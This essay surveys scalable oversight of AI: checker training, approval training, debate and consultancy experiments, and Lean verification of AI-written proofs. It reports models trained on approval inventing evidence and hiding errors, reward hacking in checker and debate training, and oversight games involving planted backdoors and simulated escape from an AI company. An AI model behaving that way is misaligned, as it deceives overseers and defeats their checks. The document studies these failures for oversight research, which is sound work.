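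The largest resulting checker, with 32 billion parameters, judged 82.4% of proofs correctly on a human-labelled test set, up from 72.5% before training. A checker that approved every proof would have scored 59%. The smallest, with 8 billion parameters, rose from 59.3% to 67.5% on ProofBench, an outside test, so some of the improvement carried over to proofs from other sources. But requiring unanimous verdicts favours proofs that are easy to judge, and it can't remove an error that all three models share.

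Training was unstable for reasons that apply to any checker rewarded only for its verdict. Early on, the models tended to accept proofs, and accepting a proof took far fewer words than rejecting it and explaining the flaw. A common way of averaging rewards over a response gives each word in a short response more weight, so training amplified these short approvals. Another common method gave long responses more weight and produced repetitive padding. Yang and colleagues combined the two methods. They also had another model withhold the reward when a critique was garbled or repeated itself, because such critiques had sometimes earned reward by ending in the right verdict. Without this filter, training could collapse within five to ten steps of the first warning signs.

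A different approach takes step labels from formal verification tools. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* describes this as a recent line of work and proposes going further by having a program, instead of a trained model, check each step. A formal tool would reject crossing out the sixes in 16/64, even though the answer, 1/4, is right. Such labels are available only where someone can express the step formally, which is easier for algebra than for a paragraph of geometric intuition.

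### Training on human approval

When a model is rewarded for human approval, the reward comes from people who may be wrong. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, training on approval raised the rate at which people accepted wrong answers by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by 18.3 points on programming, without making the model much better at either.

Nobody had told the trained model to mislead people, but on the reading task it learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively, and to make consistent arguments for wrong answers. Its programs became harder to read, and more of the faulty ones passed the tests that people wrote to check them. An overseer who measured the false acceptance rate before training would have badly underestimated the rate after training.

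The result comes from small models and from people working for minutes, so the figures are weak evidence about how a specialist with a week would do. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the time limit. Training favours whatever raises approval, and once the easy improvements run out, hiding an error better is rewarded as much as correcting it.

DeepSeek met a related problem when training R1 on general questions, where the reward came from a model trained on another AI model's preferences between pairs of responses. The team matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the reward model wouldn't learn to favor long ones. Longer training on this reward could still lead to reward hacking, so DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage.

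Uesato and colleagues suggest that asking people to approve individual actions might be safer than rewarding overall satisfaction. If an assistant shifts a user's tastes towards things that are easy to provide, the user's later satisfaction ratings rise, so training on those ratings rewards the shift. Approval given at the time of each action doesn't include that later gain. But the person giving approval has to understand the action. Measuring a chip's power consumption doesn't require knowing why its layout works, but approving each choice in the layout takes an expert.

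### From easy problems to hard ones

If people can reliably judge only easy tasks, a developer might train the model or its checker on those and hope it behaves as well on hard ones. This is called easy-to-hard generalisation. In weak-to-strong generalisation, the tasks may be the same, but the labels come from a weaker, less accurate supervisor.

OpenAI researchers tested the second idea in 2023 by training GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as the much older GPT-2. They measured how far this training raised GPT-4 above the weak supervisor, as a share of the gap between the supervisor and a strong model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the strong model scores 80% with correct labels, a score of 75% with the supervisor's labels closes three quarters of the gap. With an added training term that let GPT-4 keep confident answers that contradicted the supervisor's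 labels, it reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. Results were much weaker for predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

Researchers hope that weak labels bring out knowledge the strong model already has. This is plausible for language tasks, which resemble a lot of human writing in the training data, but less plausible for research that nobody has done. The strong model may also be more likely to copy a human overseer's mistakes than a small model's, because training on human writing taught it to predict human mistakes.

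There is direct evidence that mathematical checkers partly transfer to harder problems. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, a checker trained on human labels that covered only MATH problems found the first error in 48.0% of flawed solutions on MATH, 35.7% on OlympiadBench and 29.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest set. It still did better on the two harder sets than checkers trained on the other kinds of label. The share of sound solutions it accepted fell only from 90.1% on MATH to 86.3% on Omni-MATH, so a developer who watched only for wrongly rejected solutions would have seen little sign that the checker was missing more errors.

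A checker can also fall behind the model it supervises. In *Math-Shepherd*, using the reward model to choose among a small model's answers got 37.3% of MATH problems right, compared with 35.1% for a majority vote. After the small model was trained by reinforcement learning with *Math-Shepherd* rewards, the reward model got 41.1% and the majority vote 42.3%. Wang, Li and colleagues think the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the improved model. They also found that using a small reward model to choose a large model's answers gave worse results than a majority vote. DeepSeekMath-V2's repeated relabelling is meant to keep the checker ahead of the model, and it worked up to the level of competition proofs.

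### Rubrics where there is no answer key

For an essay or a research plan, a developer can write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a model score each response against it. Rubrics give partial credit, so training can reward a response that meets six of ten criteria more than one that meets two, even if neither would pass as finished work. In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues describe rubrics as a way to apply human standards to many responses without a person reading each one. They warn that the scores are still stand-ins for what the developer wants, and that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence.

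A rubric that adds up points for separate criteria can favour a badly flawed answer over a sound one. Suppose a rubric for a diet study gives one point each for ten things, such as reporting the sample size, listing limitations and choosing a suitable comparison group. A polished study with a useless comparison group scores nine, while a sound study that omits three minor details scores seven, so training favours the polished one. DeepSeek's proof rubric avoids this by giving 0 to any proof with a fatal flaw. A developer could apply the same rule to the diet study, but the scoring model would still have to detect that the comparison group was useless.

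Mathematicians could judge proofs, and DeepSeek trained its checker on their scores. On a fuzzy task, competent experts may score the same response differently, and a checker trained to predict their average score can earn a high reward while learning the assumptions they share. Some developers use no outside standard and reward a model when its answers agree across several attempts. This method would reward a mistake that appeared in five of eight attempts.

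## Experiments in which judges oversee systems that know more than they do

An overseer who doesn't know the right answers can ask AI systems to help judge them. To measure how well this works, experimenters choose questions whose answers they know, hide the answers from the judges and vary the help the judges get. One group might get no help, another might talk with a model, and a third might get a debate between two models. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a version of this design called sandwiching, in which the model is more capable than the judges but less capable than the experts who check the results.

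Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) were the first to test the proposal, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They gave people exam questions from MMLU and questions about 5,000-word stories from QuALITY, a reading test. A five-minute limit kept anyone from reading a whole story. People could question a language model however they liked.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
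|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model scored about 10 points higher than the model alone. They asked for separate facts before asking for an answer, and restarted the conversation to see whether the model would contradict itself. They were still overconfident. When their combined vote reached the highest confidence on the scale, it was wrong 19% of the time on MMLU and 12% on QuALITY.

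The experiment was small, with four people per task and 100 questions in each condition. Bowman and colleagues left out one person per task who did far better than the others without the model and so hardly needed it. They also revealed the right answer after each question, so people could learn when to trust the model, but nobody can give that feedback to someone overseeing new research.

### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

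A later look at the transcripts suggests a less encouraging reason for the gain. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, found that people who got an MMLU question right had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when people sent no messages at all. If questioning the model had exposed its errors, longer conversations should have helped. (Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so this doesn't show that questioning did any harm.)

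The pattern fits a simple strategy in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answer on the rest. Suppose a person knows 30% of the answers, and the model is right 60% of the time whether or not the person knows the answer. Together they get 30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%, or 72%. That is better than either would do alone, though the person never has to find a flaw in anything the model wrote. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern on QuALITY, where nobody could know the answers beforehand, so people must have gained in some other way.

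A person who defers to the model on some questions adds less as the model improves. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same person raises the total only to 96.5%. A stronger model will probably also know most of what the person knows, in which case the person adds little or nothing. On the questions where the person defers, the false acceptance rate is 100% however good the model is. As tasks approach the limits of human knowledge, the person defers on nearly every question.

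Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments with questions that few participants could answer unaided, about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban. Each question had two options. In the first, 192 people each talked to GPT-3.5 about four questions, three of which it answered correctly when asked directly. People who only talked to it scored 69%, significantly worse than the 75% they would have got by accepting its direct answer every time. Another group first read the model's arguments for both options and scored 73%, not significantly different from 75%.

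The extended version, *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), reports that the opposing arguments did help on questions the model had got wrong. It also examines 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, people worked out the answer by drawing out contradictions or combining several of the model's replies. Neither would help much with a system that is consistently wrong.

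In the second experiment, people had more time and could use outside sources. Each of 106 freelancers answered 48 questions. For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching online. Half of the freelancers also got a list of questions to look into, written by GPT-4. Those with the list scored 73%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time, so after roughly 1,700 hours of research the freelancers did no better than if they had accepted every answer. Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of these ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers who had seen GPT-4's answers.

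### Research that only adds confidence

After doing research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research helped somewhat. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. One participant who accepted a wrong answer explained that nothing had "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI".

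In a long answer, it is easy to mistake correct details for evidence that the conclusion is right. Suppose an answer about hearsay makes five true statements about the law and then applies the wrong exception. A reader can confirm all five and feel reassured. But an answer that applied the right exception might have contained the same five statements, so confirming them does little to help the reader tell which answer is right.

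The suggested questions often didn't direct people to the weak point. Subject experts reviewed the lists for the twelve questions that GPT-4 had answered wrongly, and judged only 39% of the suggestions likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Confidence in wrong answers still rose among a later group of participants who were paid $15 for each correct answer.

### Debates about a text the judge can't read

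In a debate, an opponent has a reason to look for evidence that a trusting judge would miss. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for one answer and takes questions from the judge. They assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agrees will be right only 50% of the time.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as the experts, most of them from New York University's debate team. The experts had read a science-fiction story from QuALITY, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Judges chose the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. In debates, they saw on average only 3.5% of the story. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies that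 ended in a mistake, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant, whereas in a debate the opponent could quote it.

When GPT-4 replaced the experts, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 quoted little useful evidence and argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges were correct more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, produced better debates with a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo. It wrote sixteen versions of each argument, and a model standing in for the judge picked the most persuasive.

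| Experiment | Who argued | Who judged | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | About 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the models were. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. This supports the assumption behind debate that a skilled debater gains more from having the truth on its side than from being free to make things up. It also suggests that rewarding debaters for winning might make debates more truthful.

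Much of the benefit may have come from the quotations, however. Khan and colleagues say their results apply only where debaters can show the judge verified evidence, since a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story. Other researchers noticed that their judges did better with quotations alone than with both quotations and arguments.

The judges also had an easy base rate of 50%, since each question had one right and one wrong option. If only 1% of answers were right, only about 7% of those that won a debate would be right, even with 88% accuracy, unless judges became more sceptical.

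### When the judge lacks skill

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine sets of questions, with AI models as judges. In three sets, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In the others, which included mathematics, logic and science, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was usually a weaker model.

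Debate beat consultancy both on questions about an article the judge couldn't see and on text-only questions with no article. On the article questions, debate clearly helped every judge except the weakest do better than it did alone, but giving the judge the article worked better still. On the text-only questions, one mid-strength judge did a little better with debate than alone, another showed no significant difference, and the weakest did worse.

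The judge's mistakes help explain the difference. Kenton and colleagues read twelve debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen wrongly. In eleven, the judge itself had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw. A judge can match a quotation to a claim without having read the story, but when a debater says that step four doesn't follow from step three, the judge has to work out whether it does, and it may lack that skill. The debate theorems avoid this problem by assuming that the judge correctly answers the small question left at the end of the debate.

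Kenton and colleagues also tested open consultancy, a more realistic arrangement in which the stronger model argues for the answer it prefers. Judges found it about equally convincing when it was right and when it was wrong. When a second model had to argue the other side, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers, but also some more of the right ones. On the questions without an article, the stronger model preferred the right answer 84% of the time, so average accuracy depended mostly on how often judges accepted right answers. Adding an opponent left average accuracy about the same for the best judge and lowered it for weaker ones. An overseer worried about rare, serious errors might still choose to add one.

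People have also judged debates in which the debaters had no text to quote. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions about little-known science and technology, such as the safety of mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy under consultancy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement under debate is statistically significant, but 57.6% is not far above chance.

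Combining several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy after debate to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy. Confident judgements were more reliable, but in a pooled sample of human judges, judgements made with at least 85% confidence were right only 75% of the time.

AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% and lowered a small Gemma model's from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When every panel member was a copy of the same model, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Panels of different models did better, which fits the earlier point that checkers help each other only if they make different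 mistakes.

Debate has also helped people who begin with strong opinions. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* reports that people judging claims about COVID-19 and climate change did 4% to 10% better with debate than with consultancy. People with mainstream beliefs gained the most, but debate also helped sceptics who had first misjudged a claim move towards accurate views.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

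Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens to oversight as the overseen system gets stronger. They had models of different strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. In one game the overseer judged a debate, and in another it looked for a backdoor, a hidden fault that the opponent had put into a program. The other two were Mafia, a party game about finding a secret killer, and a simulated escape from an AI company.

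Engels and colleagues rated each model's skill in each role with Elo scores, as in chess. An overseer rated d points below its opponent wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

The overseer's expected chance of winning is 50% when the two sides' scores are equal and about 9% when the overseer is 400 points behind. The researchers then compared these scores with each model's general ability, using a public rating based on people's votes between chatbots. In debate, stronger models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. In the backdoor game, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, because stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked, not because they hid them better.

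One way to oversee a much stronger model is to work up to it in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step must succeed, so more steps aren't always better. Suppose the overseer has a 400-point advantage in the game against an opponent of equal general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Crossing a 400-point gap in general ability in one step cancels that advantage, so oversight succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Four steps of 100 points succeed 85% of the time each, but only 52% together.

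With this method, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight across a gap of 400 points in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the escape simulation. The rates fall further for stronger systems. The debate figure is less impressive than it looks beside the others, because a judge guessing between two answers would be right half the time.

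Recchia and colleagues raise another problem with the debate result. The questions stayed equally hard as the judges got stronger, so the better judges may simply have known more of the answers. In research oversight, the human judge stays the same while the questions get harder as the systems improve.

### Short questions and long arguments

Debate is worth studying further. Human judges have generally done better with it than with consultancy, and some of their mistakes look fixable. When judges in Michael and colleagues' human debates chose wrongly, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence 46% of the time, and the judge had ended the debate after one round 25% of the time. Most of the experiments also prompted existing models to debate, while the theory concerns systems trained to win. Carro and colleagues cite newer work by Kenton and others in which training through debate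 led to less reward hacking than training on an AI model's ratings.

But nearly all of this evidence comes from short questions with two possible answers. Debates in the main experiments totaled about 600 to 1,000 words, less than a couple of pages of the forty-page proof in the first section. Very few published experiments test debate on long derivations or research-level claims. Carro and colleagues describe one from 2026, in which Wells and others used a weaker AI judge to train models on mathematical reasoning. Accuracy rose, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, by Elasky and others, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

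Results for a model questioning a single system are also mixed. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the theory of a person checking a model's claims, had one model question another about difficult problems from GPQA and *Humanity's Last Exam*. Answers that survived without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models, but not for others. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which each human judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. This is worrying for debate, which depends on such verdicts.

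The comparison with consultancy may also make debate look better than it is. A real system would usually argue for the answer it thinks is right, and a judge who accepted that answer would be correct much more than half the time. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a frontier model arguing for the answer it preferred.

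For now, the case for debate is strongest where the honest side can show the judge something easy to confirm, such as a quotation. An attacker who finds a false lemma in a long proof may be able to show the judge a small counterexample. But if the flaw is a missing condition that only a specialist would recognise, the judge is in the same position as the judge who lost the logic debates.

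## What a machine-checked proof settles and what people must still read

A judge in a debate may not notice that one side has used a lemma without meeting one of its conditions. A proof assistant, a program used for formal verification, will catch this because it requires a proof that every condition holds. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released AI-written proofs for Lean, a proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura began in 2013. Lean users share a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib.

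### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean file contains definitions, statements and proofs. Mickus and Petkevičius (2026), in *ProofVMM*, work through a simple example about real numbers:

if a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0, then √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2.

The definitions of real numbers and square roots come from Mathlib. The proof starts from (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, expands the left side to a − 2√(ab) + b and rearranges. An author can write out each step or call a tactic, a small program that searches for the step. Lean turns the result into a formal record of every inference, and the kernel checks that record against the statement. The check is the same whether a person, a tactic or an AI system found the proof.

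An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing part of a proof. Lean accepts the file with a warning and treats the missing part as proved. "No sorry" means that neither the theorem's proof nor anything it relies on has such a gap. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes a project in which the Lean version of one lemma matched the source paper but depended on unfinished results elsewhere.

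Authors can also add an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. They could add the theorem itself as an axiom and finish the proof in one line. A Lean command lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and "no extra axioms" means the list contains only the three that Mathlib uses. Roughly, under these axioms, equivalent propositions are equal, one can pick an element from any non-empty collection, and treating related objects as the same makes them equal. The list also shows whether the proof used a shortcut that relies on compiled code instead of the kernel.

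A passing check therefore establishes that the formal statement follows from its definitions, the imported results and the axioms, provided that the kernel has no bug. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) describes the guarantee in much the same way. The false acceptance rate for this narrow question is close to zero, so a passing check is reliable even if an AI system submits a thousand bad proofs for every good one. The overseer can ignore the ones that fail.

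### The formal statement, the published theorem and the advertised achievement

Suppose an AI system writes a ≥ 1 and b ≥ 1 in the example instead of a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0. The proof still passes with no sorry and no extra axioms, but the theorem no longer covers numbers below 1.

Lean's conventions can also change a statement's meaning. Functions in Lean must return a value for every input, so Mathlib sets the square root of a negative number to 0. If the author assumes only that a + b ≥ 0, the theorem covers a = 10 and b = −1, where it holds only because √(−10) is set to 0. In *Lean Atlas*, Yanahama and Sannai (2026) give the example of an author who writes 3/2 without specifying the kind of number. Lean treats 3 and 2 as whole numbers, rounds down and will prove that 3/2 = 1.

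Careful people make such mistakes too. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026) describes one from Flyspeck, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture about the densest packing of spheres. The formal theorem bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r, but it lets the constant c vary from one packing to another. The intended theorem has a single c for all packings. Both versions give the right limit for each packing as r grows, but only the intended one gives a bound at a fixed radius that holds for every packing.

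The kernel checks a proof only against its formal statement. It does not check whether that statement matches the published theorem, which is called statement fidelity, and a developer may advertise more than either one states. Mickus and Petkevičius audited a campaign to find faster ways of multiplying whole numbers. The campaign's website marked five of its ten goals "Proved", but only three of those proofs established the full claim, and the other two covered only particular constants. In a separate session, the AI model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 theorems that the kernel accepted, but none advanced the open goal it was working on.

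In a larger example, Meta announced in spring 2026 that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items). *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) reports that Lean users soon disputed this. Meta's paper said that the system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but one reader couldn't find a single statement in that book's translation without a fatal error. These comments were about individual books, so they don't give an error rate for the whole library.

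### A false argument that became a correct Lean proof

Bastounis and colleagues are mainly interested in what a Lean proof implies about the written proof it came from. Their simplest example is the claim that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof that factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asked it to write this argument in Lean. The factorisation can't be right, because at x = 0 it gives −1 while p(0) = 1. ChatGPT returned a proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

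The claim was true, so nothing is wrong with the Lean theorem. But someone who knew only that Lean had accepted the "translation" might conclude that the written proof was right. In this kind of translation, an AI system revises its Lean code until the kernel accepts it, and nothing in the procedure compares the Lean proof with the written one. If the written proof is wrong, the system can succeed only by finding a different proof.

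Formalisation can hide a mistake in a written proof when the argument can be repaired, but it exposes a mistake that nobody can get around. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) describes formalising his sixty-page proof that no 3 × 3 magic square consists of nine different square numbers, as a journal's reviewer had advised. One step needed certain polynomials never to take a square value, but Fukui had relied only on the fact that they are not squares of other polynomials. That is not enough, because a polynomial such as t² + 1 is not the square of another polynomial but still equals 1, a square number, at t = 0. Fukui had no proof of the stronger condition, so he had to add it to the Lean theorem as an explicit assumption, which made the gap obvious.

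### The Navier–Stokes comparison

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can blow up, meaning a smooth flow can break down within a finite time. It released a paper and a Lean version of the proof, and Bastounis and colleagues compared the two.

One lemma in the paper takes a smooth periodic function F of two variables and undoes a derivative in a fixed direction, which gives a new function, N⁻¹F. The paper bounds the first m derivatives of N⁻¹F using the first m + 4 derivatives of F, while the closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5.

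The difference comes from how the two proofs add up waves. Both break F into waves of different frequencies and need their total contribution to be finite. In the paper, four extra derivatives make the contribution of a wave with frequency k shrink roughly like 1/(1 + |k|)³, which is fast enough in two dimensions. The Lean proof makes it shrink like 1/(1 + |k|)⁴, which requires a fifth derivative.

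The Lean bound is weaker, so it neither confirms nor refutes the lemma as the paper states it. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong. They found a second mismatch in a bound involving the fluid's pressure, where the Lean proof uses a different method and reaches a different estimate.

These mismatches are in the written argument and don't affect the machine-checked theorem about blow-up, because the kernel checked that theorem using the bounds in the Lean code. F is smooth, so its fifth derivative always exists. Bastounis and colleagues themselves accept that the Lean code shows that the theorem is correct. An overseer who only has to decide whether the theorem is true can rely on the Lean proof, but an editor deciding whether to publish the paper still needs somebody to read it.

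### Can a program check the translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can always translate mathematical prose faithfully. They imagine a textbook whose author picks a polynomial p and defines n as the smallest natural number for which the equation

p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers x₁, …, x_k. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if no such n exists, then r doesn't exist either and the remark is meaningless.

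The polynomial x₁ + x₂ − n is always zero when x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so no n qualifies. Lean can still accept a translation, because Mathlib defines the smallest element of an empty set of natural numbers as 0. That makes r equal to 1, and the identity holds for a number the textbook never defined.

To avoid this, a translator would have to work out whether n exists. Even for one given n, no algorithm can always decide whether the equation has a solution. That problem is as hard as the halting problem, deciding whether a program ever stops. Deciding whether some n leaves the equation without a solution is harder still. With nine or more unknowns, no algorithm could always answer correctly even if it could consult a perfect solver for the halting problem. Definitions with more layers of "for some" and "for every" lead to even harder problems, with no upper limit on the difficulty.

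The result rules out a translator that always gives a verdict and is always right. A translator could still be useful if it sometimes answered "I can't tell" or explicitly assumed that n exists. Mathematicians usually prove that an object exists before they use it, so we can infer little from the theorem about how often translations of ordinary mathematics will fail.

Kallel and El Louadi have a simpler argument that applies to every theorem. A program, such as the Lean tool Comparator, can compare two formal statements. To compare a formal statement with a question in ordinary language, it would first need a formal version of the question, and a person would eventually have to judge whether that version means what mathematicians mean.

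AI models can help with that judgement, though they make mistakes. Venturim and colleagues had two models compare 98 definitions, lemmas and theorems from three papers with Lean code, while a separate program traced every `sorry`. The combined system correctly described how completely the code covered an item 91.8% of the time with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. But with Gemini, 17.9% of its reports that an item was fully formalised were wrong. With GPT-6 Sol, none were, but the system recognised only about half of the fully formalised items. Only seven items were fully formalised, so the figures for full formalisation are rough.

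### Reading only the top statement

To trust a theorem checked in Lean, people need to read its top statement, the definitions that statement uses and the definitions inside those. They don't need a faithful translation of the whole paper. Mickus and Petkevičius point out that a helper lemma can be trivial, strange or unlike anything in the paper. As long as the kernel accepts the complete proof, the helper can't make a faithful top statement false. In the Navier–Stokes case, people can therefore ignore the five-derivative bound.

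*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) gives a good example from the large collection of proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026. A 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, so a specialist can check what OpenAI proved without following the 199 pages.

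Those nine lines are only as good as the definition behind them, which is Lean's definition of the zeta function. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes it. The zeta function has no value at the point 1, but Lean must assign it one. Fukui recounts how this nearly spoiled an early formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which says that all the zeros except some well-understood ones have real part 1/2. If Lean's arbitrary value at 1 had been 0, the point would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been false for a reason that has nothing to do with primes. Loeffler and Stoll showed that the value is about −0.98. The current statement excludes the point 1.

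People had thus settled the wording long before Levent Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis, written with Claude, on 20 November 2026. The release consisted of 17.4 million lines of Lean and a four-page note. Dozens of people compiled the proof for themselves in the first day. By then it had also passed several independently written checkers, and two tools had confirmed that the theorem was Mathlib's own statement. Lean's developers and the Mathlib Initiative certified both the statement and the proof. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland connected the result to equivalent inequalities that don't mention zeros, which tests the definitions in another way.

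Fukui concludes that a statement deserves more scrutiny when the author of its proof chose it than when other people fixed it in advance. This matters especially for an AI system trained to produce proofs that the kernel accepts. If the system also writes the statement, training will reward an easier statement as much as a better proof.

### How much there is to read

Yanahama and Sannai built a tool, also called Lean Atlas, that finds the declarations a reader can skip. The reader can skip results used only in a theorem's proof, because the kernel has already checked them, but must check every definition in the theorem's statement and everything those definitions depend on. The tool traces these dependencies and lists what the reader still has to check. For each project, the table shows the average reduction in what must be read and one theorem close to that average.

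| Project | Declarations behind one theorem | Left to read | Average reduction in the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime number theorem | 233 | 1 | over 99% |
| Carleson's theorem (Fourier series) | 1,428 | 53 | 96.2% |
| Brownian motion | 227 | 14 | 94.4% |
| Theoretical physics library | 59 | 12 | 69.0% |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (six milestones) | 17 | 8 | 59.8% |
| Security of a digital signature scheme | 25 | 18 | 27.3% |

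The reduction in reading is smallest for the signature scheme because most of that project is definitions. The figures also count declarations rather than hours of reading and assume that Mathlib's definitions are right.

Kallel and El Louadi measured the reading required for ten AI-made results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The proofs take up 20.6 MB and the statement files 55.6 KB, so about 0.26% of the Lean code needs human judgement. But the statement files contain 218 definitions written specially for the release, and readers must compare each one with its standard meaning. A result about arranging points on spheres needed 60 of them, while one in Ramsey theory, a branch of combinatorics, needed 3. For a result about the closest vector problem, OpenAI used its own definitions of Turing machines and of NP. OpenAI's records describe the whole collection as "agent-reviewed", meaning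 that AI agents reviewed it.

Using Mathlib's definitions wherever they exist would reduce this work, because many people have already read and used them. When an author has to write a new definition, reviewers can test it on cases whose answer they know. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) includes instructions for AI auditors that suggest running such tests and trying to prove or disprove special cases of the theorem.

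AI-written code doesn't seem to make statements grow as fast as proofs. *Lean Census* (2026) compared libraries written by AI systems with libraries written by people. The median statement was 44 to 49 tokens long in the AI-written libraries and 31 to 35 in the others, while the median proof was 22 to 49 tokens long compared with 10 to 17. (Tokens here are the words and symbols of the code.)

### A dispute over 223 lines

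One of the August results was a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is roughly that certain infinite groups can be recovered from an algebra built out of them. Within a day, someone claimed in a published critique that OpenAI's groups did not satisfy the infinite conjugacy class condition, which the conjecture requires. A mathematician at OpenAI rebutted the critique, others found an apparent mistake in it, and it looked machine-written. Kallel and El Louadi report that the dispute was still open four weeks later, and that some people had tried to settle it by asking language models.

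The formal statement is 223 lines long and includes 22 special definitions. Kallel and El Louadi note that it lists the disputed property as a requirement and defines it in the standard way. But they argue that nobody can settle the dispute by reading the statement alone, because the question is whether the lemmas about this property apply to the groups OpenAI constructed.

That objection seems wrong if their description of the statement is right. When a theorem says that groups with a certain property exist, the kernel accepts the proof only if the groups in it have that property as defined. The objection could still be true of the written paper, as with the false factorisation, but it could be true of the Lean theorem only if a definition were faulty or the kernel had a bug.

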